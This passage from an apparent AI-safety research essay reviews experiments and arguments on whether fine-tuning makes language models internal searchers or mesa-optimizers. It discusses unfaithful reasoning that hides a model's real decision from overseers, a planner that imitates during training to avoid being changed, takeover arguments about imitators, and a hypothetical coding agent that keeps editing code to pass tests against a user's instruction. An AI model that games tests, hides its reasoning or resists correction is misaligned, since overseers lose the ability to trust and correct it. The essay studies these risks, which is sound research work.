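This is strong evidence that, on this puzzle, a model's habits of written search affect how much it gains from RL, but the RL experiments all used small models and no other kind of puzzle. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a similar pattern on problems that a model can solve by reasoning forwards or backwards. RL made models better at whichever strategy they had seen in supervised training, but models that had seen only one strategy did not improve on problems suited to the other.

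Late in training, Qwen stopped writing comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and just listed one attempt after another until one was right. It had apparently begun to evaluate the attempts in its activations instead of in the text. A simple rule can compare a number with a target, so this is far short of a full internal search, but it shows that RL can move part of a written search into the activations.

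### Teaching search as text

Developers can also train a model directly on written searches. Two projects from 2024, Searchformer and *Stream of Search*, ran ordinary search programs on puzzles, recorded each step as text, and trained language models to reproduce the records. In Searchformer's records, a line beginning with "create" adds a maze square to the list of squares to explore, along with the distance travelled to reach it and an estimate of the distance left, and a line beginning with "close" marks a square as finished. *Stream of Search* used written steps for exploring, backtracking and verifying in the number game Countdown. Models trained on these records, which included failed attempts, did better on new problems than models trained only on the best solutions.

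In *Guided Stream of Search*, Moon, Park and Song (2024) added RL to this approach. They took a model's failed searches on Countdown, inserted a correct step, and let the model continue from there. Training on the successful results raised accuracy by 13%, and adding RL increased the gain to 20%. RL gave no improvement when the earlier fine-tuning had used only the model's own unaided searches.

A model trained on search records learns to write text that looks like a search, but that text may not produce its answers. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested this with small transformers trained from scratch on 30-by-30 mazes. The training data included records from the A* algorithm, so the researchers could check every step a model wrote. Models trained on correct records often reached the right path after an invalid search. Models trained on records swapped between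 mazes, so that each record described a different maze from the one in the prompt, did about as well, and better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. RL with GRPO then raised accuracy without making the written searches more valid.

These results seem to conflict with the Countdown experiments, where placeholder text didn't help. The length of the answer may explain the difference. A path through a large maze takes many tokens to write, so a model can work it out while writing the answer. A Countdown answer is a single short formula, so the model has far fewer tokens in which to do this.

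### A chess model whose reasoning doesn't match its moves

Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, studied how supervised training affects the reasoning that RL later produces. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model that played chess very badly, and compared two main kinds of supervised data. "Best Move" data gives a position and asks for the best move with no reasoning. "Best Line" data asks for the next four to six moves by the two sides, followed by how much the line changes a chess engine's evaluation.

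The largest runs used 60 million tokens, mixing one of these datasets with smaller amounts of other chess data. The researchers then applied a variant of GRPO to about 16,000 problems. In each problem, the model had to find the best move in a position, pick the best or worst of five given moves, or list all the legal moves of one piece. The model could reason in writing before it answered, and the reward depended on the answer.

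| Measure | Best Move, before RL | Best Move, after RL | Best Line, before RL | Best Line, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen moves that are legal | 55% | 98% | 52% | 93% |
| Average rank of the legal moves (1 is best, 0 is worst) | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Finds the best of five moves | 29% | 60% | 28% | 57% |
| Finds the worst of five moves | 33% | 58% | 33% | 62% |
| Moves mentioned in the reasoning that are legal | 48% | 83% | 48% | 88% |
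| Quality of the reasoning (1 to 10) | 5.0 | 2.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Finds checkmate in unusual positions | 7.0% | 5.3% | 8.3% | 8.5% |

The Best Move and Best Line models ended up similarly strong, but only the Best Line model's reasoning stayed consistent with its moves. In one example, the Best Move model wrote about moving its king to f2 and making its rooks more active, then played b2b3, which it had never mentioned.

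Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, rated the reasoning for effectiveness, efficiency, and how well it fitted the chosen move, which the researchers call faithfulness. The quality score is the average of these three ratings. The model's faithfulness ratings correlated at 0.68 and 0.43 with those of two of the researchers, so individual scores are rough. Scale also matters, since in smaller runs with 15 million tokens the quality score fell sharply after RL on either kind of data, to 2.1 for Best Move and 2.4 for Best Line.

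The strongest model was trained on the two large datasets in turn and had an average rank of 0.83 and a quality score of 4.8. It chose better moves than gpt-oss-120b, whose average rank was 0.66, but it did badly in full games against OpenAI's o3.

The researchers also tried to teach search directly. A program explored lines of play with the Stockfish engine and described the search in words, including which branches it dropped and why. Training on this data made the model worse. After RL, its average rank was 0.53, compared with 0.71 for a Best Move run of the same size. Much of the text was stock phrases. A smaller model trained on it could soon predict 71% of the tokens almost with certainty, and most of its remaining uncertainty was about the moves and evaluations.

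### Where the chess model decides

Given the mismatch, the Best Move model probably doesn't choose its moves by following the argument it writes. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that it may have "already decided" on a move and then tried to justify it. This is plausible because supervised training taught the model to go straight from a position to a move. RL could have improved that ability while the written reasoning drifted.

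But the study doesn't establish whether the model settles on a move while reading the position, while writing its reasoning, or only when it reaches the answer. The text could also help in a way the judge can't see, such as by giving the model more forward passes to work with. The researchers report no test with the reasoning removed, which would have distinguished some of these possibilities.

Even an early decision wouldn't show that the model searches internally, because a large set of heuristics can also map a position to a good move, and Best Move training rewards that mapping. Internal search remains possible here, since Leela, another chess network, can look ahead within a forward pass.

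The checkmate results are evidence against internal search in the Best Move model. The test used 600 positions, each with at least one move that gives checkmate, so a player that tried every legal move and checked the result would find one. After RL, the Best Move model succeeded in 5.3% of the positions, while gpt-oss-120b succeeded in 78%. The Best Move model therefore doesn't seem to reliably look even one move ahead. The positions had unusual combinations of pieces, though, so it might have failed because it misread the board.

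The Best Line model's written reasoning doesn't prove that the model searches in its text. The judge measured whether the text and the move agreed, but they would also agree if the model chose a move early and then wrote an explanation to fit it. Testing whether the move depends on the text requires changing the text and checking whether the move changes.

### Removing or altering the reasoning

The usual test lets a model write its reasoning, changes that text, and makes the model answer immediately. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, set out what each change can show:

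| Change to the reasoning | If accuracy stays high | If accuracy falls |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it, or replace it with meaningless tokens | The model can answer without its content | The model needed its content |
| Keep only the beginning | The answer was already settled by that point | The model can't do the remaining work at once |
| Shuffle the sentences or tokens | The answer is readable in any order | Nothing certain about the text, since models that write the same text can react differently |

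These changes were applied to three distilled models and Qwen3-32B. On MATH500, replacing the reasoning with a neutral token lowered accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points. Meaningless tokens gave no higher accuracy than an empty space, so the benefit of reasoning didn't come merely from extra forward passes.

Qwen3-32B solved 13%, 33% and 60% of AIME 2024 problems when its written reasoning was cut off after the first quarter, half and three quarters. The correct answer already appeared in the text before the cutoff in 16%, 38% and 68% of cases. The model could rarely finish a solution in its activations after the cutoff.

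The number of layers limits how many dependent steps a search in the activations can take. To measure this limit, He, Fan and colleagues trained small transformers to combine a sequence of rotations from a set of 60, where the order matters and each result depends on the one before. Without writing intermediate results, a two-layer network could combine about eight rotations, a four-layer network about 30, and an eight-layer network about 110. Networks that wrote each intermediate result handled every length tested, up to 128. When the researchers erased those results, accuracy fell to about one in 60, the same as guessing.

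If a model's accuracy falls when its written reasoning is removed, that shows the model relies on the writing to solve the problem, but not that it couldn't have learned another way. Some of the rotation problems have a shortcut that a single forward pass could use, yet Qwen3 models without written reasoning did no better than guessing on those too.

### Comparing accuracy without reasoning before and after RL

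To find out whether RL's improvements depend on written reasoning, researchers need to measure accuracy with and without it, before and after training. Suppose a model solves 20% of problems with written reasoning and 10% without it. If RL raises these figures to 60% and 12%, nearly all the improvement depends on the written reasoning. If it raises them to 60% and 55%, most of the improvement is in the activations. Researchers would then need further tests to tell whether the model searches in its activations or has learned better heuristics.

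He, Fan and colleagues made part of this comparison. In one RL run on Qwen3-8B, accuracy on MATH500 with the reasoning deleted was 30% after 45 training steps and 27% after 255, which gives no sign that problem-solving moved into the activations. But accuracy with reasoning also fell, from 85% to 78%, and they report no measurement from before RL. Qwen3-8B had also already been post-trained.

The test can give misleading results. In three of their 22 RL-trained models, accuracy was the same whatever the researchers did to the text. One of these models scored 32.5% every time, even with its full reasoning. The forced answers did not depend on the text, so the researchers left all three models out of their main comparison. A sensible first step is to check that the forced answer is about as accurate as the model's normal one when the reasoning is intact.

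Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, followed the role of reasoning through RL on 40 puzzle-like tasks. Their main experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, already instruction-tuned. They cut the reasoning off after each token and measured how likely the model's answer was at that point:

importance of reasoning = average over k of the difference between p(answer | first k tokens) and p(answer | all tokens)

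The difference here is a statistical distance between the two probabilities. A score near zero means the model would give the same answer with hardly any of its reasoning. The score fell during RL on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. It rose on some others, including Countdown.

The researchers then trained a second copy of the model to answer directly. Where the first copy's reasoning had become both unimportant and too vague for another model to follow, the second copy did about as well and was five percentage points ahead on average. Where the reasoning was still important or clear, the first copy was 18 points ahead.

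So RL can improve a model on some tasks without improving its written search. The tasks with near-zero scores included small sudoku grids and problems from the game of Go, where people would normally try several moves. But Yu and colleagues didn't look for search in the activations. For one of these tasks, transforming a grid of numbers, they suggest the model learned shortcuts.

A small amount of supervised training can change this. On eight tasks where reasoning had become irrelevant, Yu and colleagues trained the model before RL on 64 examples of reasoning from o3-mini, leaving out the final answers. After RL, the importance score was about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without the examples, and accuracy was higher. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar effect. One model trained by RL without such examples stopped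 reasoning and repeated a few sentences before each answer, while models that had first learned from written reasoning stayed coherent.

Another test gives one model's reasoning to other models, which should answer more accurately with it if the text contains the work behind the answer. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) trained two models with GRPO on medical calculations and gave their reasoning to five others. Both trained models became more accurate. For one, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the models given its reasoning improved too. For the other, a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, they didn't. Its improvement may have been in its activations, or its text may have helped it in a way that other models couldn't use.

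### Whether written search makes the system a mesa-optimizer

If we count the written reasoning as part of the system, a model that solves Countdown by trial and error fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer fairly well. It tries several formulas and scores them against the target in its input. Nobody programmed the order of its attempts or told it when to give up on one. Dionisopoulos and colleagues similarly describe reasoning in language models as a kind of "self-guided search".

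*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) objects that the text may not carry out the computation it seems to describe, citing the maze experiments, in which irrelevant search records were as useful as correct ones. This objection is strong for those models but much weaker for a model that loses most of its accuracy without its written reasoning.

Another objection is that the search's target in Countdown comes from the prompt and changes with it. The model therefore resembles Wentworth's retargetable search, but this gives little reason to think that training produced a lasting objective of the model's own, which is the main worry about mesa-optimizers.

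The term can also be too broad to be useful. Some people apply it to every large language model since GPT-3 because these models can learn a new task from examples in the prompt. By that standard the base model already qualifies, so we learn nothing about fine-tuning by applying the term to a fine-tuned model.

Including the text is reasonable when deleting it removes the ability and the comparisons in it determine the answer. Even with the text included, claim (c), that RL fine-tuning adds significant pressure towards mesa-optimizers, holds only under certain conditions. RL strengthened written search in Qwen, which already did some before RL, but not in unprimed Llama. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, RL often made the written reasoning less important.

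Even when a model searches in its written reasoning, an overseer can't see the whole search. The activations determine which options the model writes down, and Qwen's switch to silent checking shows that a model can stop writing down why it rejects them.

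## Supervised tuning on tasks that require predicting agents

Fine-tuning with RL might favour search, and according to claim (d), supervised tuning of a pretrained bundle of heuristics would too, if the task is to predict what goal-directed agents will do. This supervised training only requires the model to give a high probability to the agent's next action, and doesn't reward it for reaching a goal. But if the agent plans, the model may have to solve the agent's planning problem to predict that action.

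### Inferring a goal and then a route

Suppose a woman is walking through a city with a square grid of streets. She is going either to the station, due east, or to the museum, far to the northeast, and at first the two are equally likely. People going to the station head east at 90% of crossings. People going to the museum do so at 50%, because they have to go just as far north. At the first crossing, the woman heads east. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she is going to the station is now

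(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.64

If she heads east again, it rises to 0.76. The chance that she heads east a third time is then

0.764 × 0.9 + 0.236 × 0.5 = 0.81

This is easy arithmetic for a model that has already learned the figures of 90% and 50%. But if roadworks block the next street, the woman will take whichever detour suits her destination, and a model that has not seen this closure in training has to work out a good detour to the station and another to the museum. If it finds those detours by comparing routes, it is doing internal search, even though its output is only a probability.

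The model could instead learn regularities of behaviour, such as "people mostly keep going the way they were going" or "people avoid the steep street". It can apply these rules without inferring an agent's goal or working out a plan. They are enough when the same situations keep recurring or when the agents act out of habit. Even where the goal matters, a rule such as "take the open street that points most nearly towards the goal" will often predict a planner's next step.

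Training also puts little pressure on a model to get rare cases right. Suppose people choose between two streets with odds of 90 to 10 at every crossing, and a model predicts this correctly except at blocked crossings, where it gives each option 50%. If 1% of crossings are blocked, the model's average loss is only about 1% higher than that of a perfect predictor. So the pressure towards planning depends on how often the tuning data contains steps that a model can predict only by planning. Leela's training data, which came from a tree search, is an extreme case.

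### Early networks for predicting agents

Researchers trained networks to predict agents well before the current language models. *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) introduced ToMnet, which learned to predict artificial agents by observing their behaviour. According to *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023), one part of the network summarizes an agent's character from its past actions, another estimates its current mental state, and a third uses both to predict what the agent will do in a new situation.

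Some agents could see only part of their world, so they sometimes acted on false beliefs. ToMnet learned to predict these actions without any instruction about beliefs. It also generalized well to new kinds of agents, though it needed a lot of training data. None of its three parts is a hand-written planner. Its accurate predictions don't show whether the trained network solved the agents' problems or only recognized types of behaviour.

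### Theory-of-mind training and its shortcuts

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. In the classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The test-taker must say where Sally will look when she returns. Second-order questions nest one belief inside another, as in "Where does Anne think Sally will look?", and some datasets include questions up to the fourth order.

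These questions mostly test whether a model can keep track of who saw what. Once the model has inferred that Sally believes the marble is in the basket, it has no planning left to do. Even a perfect score would therefore be better evidence that the model infers mental states than that it plans.

Models can also score highly on theory-of-mind questions with little or no written reasoning. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on questions up to the third order and tested them on the fourth. Supervised training on answers alone raised a 0.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 24% to 88%. RL worked about as well, but the written reasoning almost disappeared in the smaller models. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers became 88% shorter, while its accuracy on Hi-ToM,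 a set of generated stories, rose from 41% to 79%.

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, used RL to train seven versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, each on a different combination of three datasets. The versions improved greatly on the datasets they were trained on. On OpenToM, which was not used in training, they scored between 57% and 62%, while the original model scored 59% when asked to reason step by step. A version trained on the first three orders of Hi-ToM got 73% of first-order questions right but 94% of fourth-order ones, which were not in its training data. Fourth-order questions should be harder, so Sarangi and Salam suspected that the model was exploiting a pattern in the stories.

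Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, identified such a pattern. The answer to a question such as "Where does Nathan think Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are?" is nearly always where the beans were when Nathan left. This rule alone scores 95% on Hi-ToM and 99% on its third- and fourth-order questions. Four of the eight datasets they examined had shortcuts, including all three that Sarangi and Salam trained on.

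Their method is also useful for checking other tuning data. They ask a language model to propose shortcut rules, turn each rule into a simple program, and run it on held-out questions. A rule counts as a shortcut if it beats guessing, or always giving the most common answer, by at least 20 percentage points. They also check whether surface features, such as the length of an answer option, indicate which answer is right.

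Zhong and colleagues then trained models on OpenToM, in which they had found no shortcuts. The table gives accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Test | Before training | Supervised training | RL with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM | 46.4% | 83.1% | 89.1% |
| OpenToM stories with a small edit that reverses the answer | 46.0% | 66.0% | 81.2% |
| Second-order OpenToM questions, after training only on first-order ones | 45.7% | 65.3% | 74.3% |
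| ToMATO, a dataset of conversations | 67.5% | 56.8% | 70.4% |
| ExploreToM, a dataset of stories | 62.0% | 63.5% | 71.0% |

Supervised training generalized to second-order questions in the same dataset. On the other two datasets it either helped very little or lowered performance, which would be expected if the model had learned rules specific to OpenToM. RL transferred better, though only modestly to ToMATO. Its advantage on OpenToM depended on written reasoning; without it, RL reached only 78.7%, below supervised training. These results are therefore evidence against (d) as it applies to the activations, but a benchmark that hardly requires planning can't refute it.

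### Training models to anticipate a reaction

Predicting an action takes more than knowing what someone believes. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write an if-then rule before answering. One such rule is that if Noor believes a pitcher holds oat milk, she will make a latte with it. Supervised training on rules and answers gave an average accuracy of 61.4%, compared with 66.7% for training on answers alone. RL that rewarded correct answers and the if-then format reached 74.2%.

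A rule of this kind links a belief to an action without comparing any options, so it describes a heuristic. The reward didn't measure whether the rule was true or whether the model used it. The tests came from the same four datasets as the training data, and two of those datasets have shortcuts, according to Zhong and colleagues.

Negotiation comes closer to what (d) describes, because a good offer depends on how the other side will respond. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) used supervised training to teach a 4-billion-parameter model to write down what the other party seems to want, choose its own move, and then predict the reaction. GPT-5.2 supplied the training examples. Across four negotiation games, the model's average score rose from 0.454 to 0.546, compared with 0.500 after training on moves alone. Prompting the model to follow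 the same steps without this training lowered its score to 0.353.

The training improved the model's predictions of the other party's next action by about 30 percentage points, from roughly 54%. The model was already fairly good at inferring preferences, and improved much less at this. Across the trained versions, those that predicted actions better also negotiated better, while skill at inferring preferences made little difference.

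This is the best evidence here that supervised training on predicting agents can make a model act more effectively, but it doesn't show that the model searches. In the written steps, the prediction comes after the move, so it can't influence that move. The model also considers only one move at a time, whereas a search would predict the reactions to several moves and then choose one. The model might have learned to do this in its activations, but Hua and colleagues didn't test for it. Prediction and success are also only correlated, so both could have improved for another reason, such as better examples.

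### Goals inside a network that predicts agents

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) examined what a network represents when it learns to predict agents. They trained networks from scratch on records of what agents observed and did in two simple worlds. In one, an agent on a seven-by-seven grid with four walls and eight coloured squares had to visit certain colours in a certain order. In the other, a simulated four-legged robot did a similar task by controlling its eight joints.

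The records contained no rewards and no mention of goals. The grid agents followed shortest paths that a program had calculated, while the robot's behaviour came from an agent trained with RL. The networks learned to predict the next action and, as a secondary task, the next observation.

In the grid world, the colours formed four fixed pairs, and each pair was one subgoal. Probes predicted the agent's current subgoal from the network's activations with about 30% accuracy in the early layers and about 50% from the middle layers onwards, compared with 25% for guessing. These figures cover whole episodes, including early steps when the agent has hardly revealed where it is going. As the agent took more steps, the probes assigned more probability to the right subgoal, much as the belief about the station rises from 0.5 to 0.64 and then 0.76.

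The researchers then tested whether they could use these representations to control behaviour. For each subgoal, they trained a small controller that changes the activations in the middle of the network while leaving its weights fixed. With a controller switched on, the network produced the actions of an agent pursuing that subgoal. Switching on several controllers in turn let the network solve tasks that were longer than those in training and combined the subgoals in new orders. So the network had learned reusable ways of pursuing goals, although it was trained only to predict what others did.

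Those controllers needed labels for the subgoals, so the researchers trained a second network, the metacontroller, to generate controllers from the activations without labels. During training, it had access to the whole episode, including future steps, and was trained to improve the first network's predictions of the agent's actions. It learned to keep one controller running for many steps and to change it almost exactly when the agent changed subgoals. This worked only when the first network was already trained and its weights stayed fixed. When the two networks were trained together, the metacontroller usually switched controllers only once, at the start.

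The control was far from perfect. When the researchers switched on the metacontroller's code for one colour in the middle of an unrelated robot episode, the robot reached that colour 36% of the time, compared with 23% without the change.

Finally, they used RL on a grid task with six subgoals in a row, twice as many as in the training records. The only reward was for completing the whole sequence, and one wrong colour ended the attempt. Ordinary RL fine-tuning with GRPO failed because the pretrained network had only about a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding by sampling one action after another. They also trained a new policy to choose among the metacontroller's codes instead, a method they call "internal RL". Each code stayed active until the next switch, so a few choices of subgoal replaced dozens of choices of single steps. This policy reached a high success rate on both the grid task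 and a robot task, while GRPO and the other methods tested learned neither within a million episodes.

The experiment supports the first half of the argument for (d), that predicting agents can teach a network to infer goals, and also shows that the same network can pursue those goals. But none of the tests measured whether the network compares alternative routes. On a small grid with four walls, simple rules for moving towards a colour would often work. The trial and error over subgoals took place in the RL training, outside the frozen network. The networks also started from random weights, so the experiment doesn't show what fine-tuning adds to a base model.

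### Simulating a planner and being one

A model that predicts the woman's detour by comparing routes is searching, but it evaluates the routes by the goal it infers she has. If the evidence suggested she was going to the museum, the same machinery would look for routes there. A good predictor also reproduces the agent's limits. To predict a beginner's chess moves, a model has to give high probability to bad moves, so stronger search helps only if the model can also work out what the beginner would miss.

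The difference becomes less clear when the model generates behaviour itself. Suppose it continues the woman's walk by sampling one step at a time. Each sampled step counts as evidence about her destination, so the model becomes more certain of either the station or the museum. An ideal predictor would produce the same mix of routes as someone who chose the station with probability 0.76 and the museum otherwise, then walked there. Each route would look like the path of an agent with a fixed destination. If software turns the model's outputs into real actions, a model predicting a planner does what the planner would do.

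### Whether imitating people produces a dangerous planner

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter reject six arguments by some writers on AI risk that a sufficiently good imitator of people would contain a planner that pursues its own ends. They start by observing that no human has ever gained total control over humanity. A system that did so would be a very poor imitation of a human, and training pushes an imitator towards being a good one.

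The argument closest to (d) comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky. If a model can simulate people reasoning from ends to means, then the ability to reason this way must exist somewhere inside it. In Cohen and Hutter's version, this part of the model will then discover that gaining control over people best serves its ends.

They reply that predicting people requires the kind of reasoning people do, which is fairly good but a bit lazy, not the kind that would use every available resource. They also point out that a planning routine takes a goal, a set of possible actions and a model of the world, and returns a plan. If the routine works out which emails would get computers manufactured, nothing happens until someone sends them. The imitator uses the plan only to predict what a person would do.

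Cohen and Hutter accept that an imitator might need some human-like planning ability, and deny only that it would use this ability for its own ends. They therefore dispute the danger, but not the claim that predicting agents favours search. The point about unsent emails is also weaker for a model that works as an agent, because software carries out its outputs. Safety then depends on how closely those outputs resemble what a person would do.

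An older argument by Yudkowsky instead places the planner in the part of the model that chooses what to think about. Good prediction sometimes requires such choices, and they serve the goal of predicting accurately, so this part might seek control of the outside world to predict better. Cohen and Hutter reply that its choices have only ever affected the calculation of a single prediction. The simplest account of what these choices affect ends with that calculation, so the model has no reason to learn that they could affect anything else.

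David Krueger, an AI researcher, suggested that "achieve X as well as possible" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a person would", so an imitator might learn the simpler idea from human data and go far beyond human behaviour. Cohen and Hutter answer that the model has to fit all of its data. People visibly don't do everything possible to reach their goals, and a model that predicted ordinary human behaviour in most situations but perfect optimization in a few would be needlessly complicated.

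They also consider a planner that imitates people during training only to avoid being changed, an idea they adapt from Hubinger and colleagues. Such a network would need one part that predicts what a person would do and a planner that approves the prediction every time. "A rock could do that", they write, so training should replace the planner with something simpler or more useful. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive, partly because it depends on the network's architecture.

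All these replies assume that the training data comes from people. They would be less reassuring about a model tuned to reproduce the moves of a strong search program or the answers of a model trained by RL. Cohen and Hutter themselves regard RL agents that plan over the long term as a serious danger, since developers train them to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible.

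### What tuning adds to pretraining

Pretraining text is already full of agents, which blurs the contrast that claim (d) draws. Kobayashi and colleagues describe pretraining as a form of imitation learning in which the agents' goals, rewards and mental states are hidden. A short period of tuning may therefore add little to any pressure towards search that pretraining already exerted.

Tuning could still matter by changing the share of examples that can't be predicted without solving someone's problem. Most sentences in a novel or a news report can be predicted without doing so, but a tuning set could consist entirely of moves by skilled planners in unfamiliar situations. Knowing how many of the tuning examples resemble the blocked street helps in judging a particular run. If a simple behavioural rule predicts nearly all of them, the run selects only weakly for planning.

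A fair test of (d) would tune two copies of the same base model, one on the moves of agents that plan and the other on an equal number of moves by agents that follow fixed rules. Researchers could then put both copies in situations where habits fail, and examine the internals of the copies and the base model for candidate plans that gain or lose strength depending on their outcomes. None of these studies made that comparison.

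## Judging whether a model that searches has an objective of its own

A model that predicts a walker's detour by comparing routes is searching, but it looks for routes that suit the walker. So to decide whether a model is a mesa-optimizer, we also need to know what standard it uses to compare options, and whether that standard stays the same when the prompt changes.

### Where a search gets its goal

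In a Countdown puzzle, the goal comes from the prompt, so the model can use the same search for any target. The main risk from a model like this is what people ask it to do.

A goal can also be fixed in the weights. Suppose developers train an agent to reach a red cross in a series of mazes that contain no instruction to do so. In a maze without a red cross, the agent may still head for something determined by its training. A model with a fixed goal could pursue it against instructions.

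The two can be combined. A model might always aim for a high score and use the prompt to work out what earns one. It would appear to follow instructions until they conflicted with getting a high score.

The model may also have no separable goal. The Sokoban network, for example, has no separate part that you could replace to give it a different goal. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, proposes describing language models by their cognitive patterns, meaning any computations in the model that influence its actions, such as a robot's rule to grab rubbish when it detects some straight ahead. Training strengthens some patterns and weakens others. This description suits a model with no separable goal because none of the patterns has to represent a goal for the whole system.

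One way to distinguish these cases is to change the stated goal while keeping the situation the same. Suppose RL has rewarded a coding agent for making tests pass, and a user asks it to leave the code alone and explain why the tests fail. An agent that takes its goal from the prompt will stop editing, while one with a fixed goal of passing tests will keep trying to edit. A mixture might stop in some projects and not in others, and no single aim would predict which.

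### Shah's objection to a clean division

In the forum discussion of the 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubted that capable systems would divide into an objective and a set of capabilities. He thought training could plausibly produce systems whose broad abilities also work in fairly new domains, but which pursue no single obvious objective there. He gave the example of a person who wants a family and later decides to devote their life to public service instead, and he added that most people never work out their ultimate goal.

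Shah also pointed out that search works in new situations only if the system can identify its options, predict their consequences and judge how good those consequences are. A model could fail at any of these. The familiar worry is that a mesa-optimizer will competently pursue the wrong goal in a new situation, which requires it to identify its options and predict their consequences correctly.

Another participant asked whether messy systems of this kind would be much more efficient than cleanly divided ones. Shah suspected they would be more efficient, but wasn't sure. He didn't claim that they are safer, and said they might be more dangerous because their objectives could change.

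The objection is persuasive about what to expect by default, and the Sokoban network fits it. But a system without a separate objective can still have stable preferences, which researchers can measure from its behaviour.

### Predicting preferences from training

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested whether an agent's training history predicts what it will pursue in new situations. They trained small image-processing networks from scratch with PPO on random eight-by-eight mazes, each containing a goal object in one of three colours and one of four shapes. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 points for every other step.

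Some agents trained on one goal, and others went on to train on a second. In some runs, the mazes also contained a distractor, an object that didn't affect the reward. Brown and Young then put each of the 298 resulting agents in mazes containing two objects, 100 times for each of 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first, if any. Some of these objects had colours or shapes that had never been goals.

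The agents' choices were fairly consistent, though nothing in training required them to be. When the researchers fitted a single score to each object for each agent, the scores predicted the agent's preference in about 90% of the pairs not used in the fitting, excluding near-ties.

To predict preferences from the training history alone, they developed a method called latent policy gradients. It replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers that determine how much the agent values each colour and shape. An object's value, v, is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and the chance that the agent reaches it when it is the only object is

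e^v / (1 + e^v)

The method then simulates training on these ten numbers. Each stage raises the values of the goal's features until the goal's total reaches a fixed level. In the full method, some features can also gain value faster than others, and training on one feature can affect another.

Suppose that the fixed level is 1, all values start at zero, and all features learn equally fast. The method then gives these values after two stages:

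| Goals, in order | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

In the first row, the second stage leaves the old values in place. In the second row, red already has some value when the second stage begins, so training adds less, and crosses gain only half as much. The real agents behaved similarly. After training on a blue diamond and then a red cross, an agent still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. An agent trained on a red diamond before a red cross valued crosses much less than one trained only on a red cross.

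Brown and Young measured the error of their predictions by KL divergence, where 0 is perfect:

| Prediction method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Equal chances for every outcome | 0.368 |
| Last training stage only | 0.207 |
| All stages, ignoring their order | 0.155 |
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 |
| Separate scores fitted to each agent's own choices | 0.092 |

The middle three figures are for agents held out from fitting. On the agents used for fitting, the method identified the object the agent reached more often in 88% of pairs, or 79% by a measure that excludes attempts in which the agent reached neither. The method also worked fairly well on two-stage agents when fitted only on single-stage agents, with an error of 0.185, compared with 0.378 for predicting equal chances.

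An agent's final goal can't be inferred from its last stage of training. The order of the stages mattered in particular cases but added little to the predictions overall. Old preferences may have survived partly because nothing discouraged them, since in runs without distractors the old goal was absent from the second stage. If so, developers who want to remove a goal would have to train the agent in situations where pursuing that goal reduces its reward.

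The agents in these experiments were very different from language models. They were trained without pretraining, in at most two stages, and with one random seed each. The researchers also didn't look for search inside the networks, and a rule such as "move towards crosses" could produce the same consistent preferences, so those preferences aren't evidence of search. Finding search wouldn't be evidence of a lasting goal either.

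### Optimizing and merely inferring

A search can also serve to draw conclusions rather than to bring something about. In another forum discussion, one participant suggested that pretraining already produces a mesa-optimizer, because language models learn to do induction (drawing general conclusions from evidence) on the text in their prompts. Abram Demski was reluctant to use the term for this and distinguished mesa-optimizers from "mere mesa-induction".

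An inferring system looks for the conclusion that best fits the evidence, while an optimizing system in Demski's sense looks for the action that best serves a goal. Demski wasn't convinced by experiments in which language models plan ahead, because such planning could still be "purely epistemic", meaning it only serves prediction. A model that represents "rabbit" before writing a line of verse might just be predicting that the line will end with that word.

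The distinction isn't perfectly sharp. Demski accepted that good inference in principle involves some agency, especially when time is limited and a system has to choose what to think about. The other participant was happy to use the term "mesa-induction" but regarded induction as a restricted kind of optimization.

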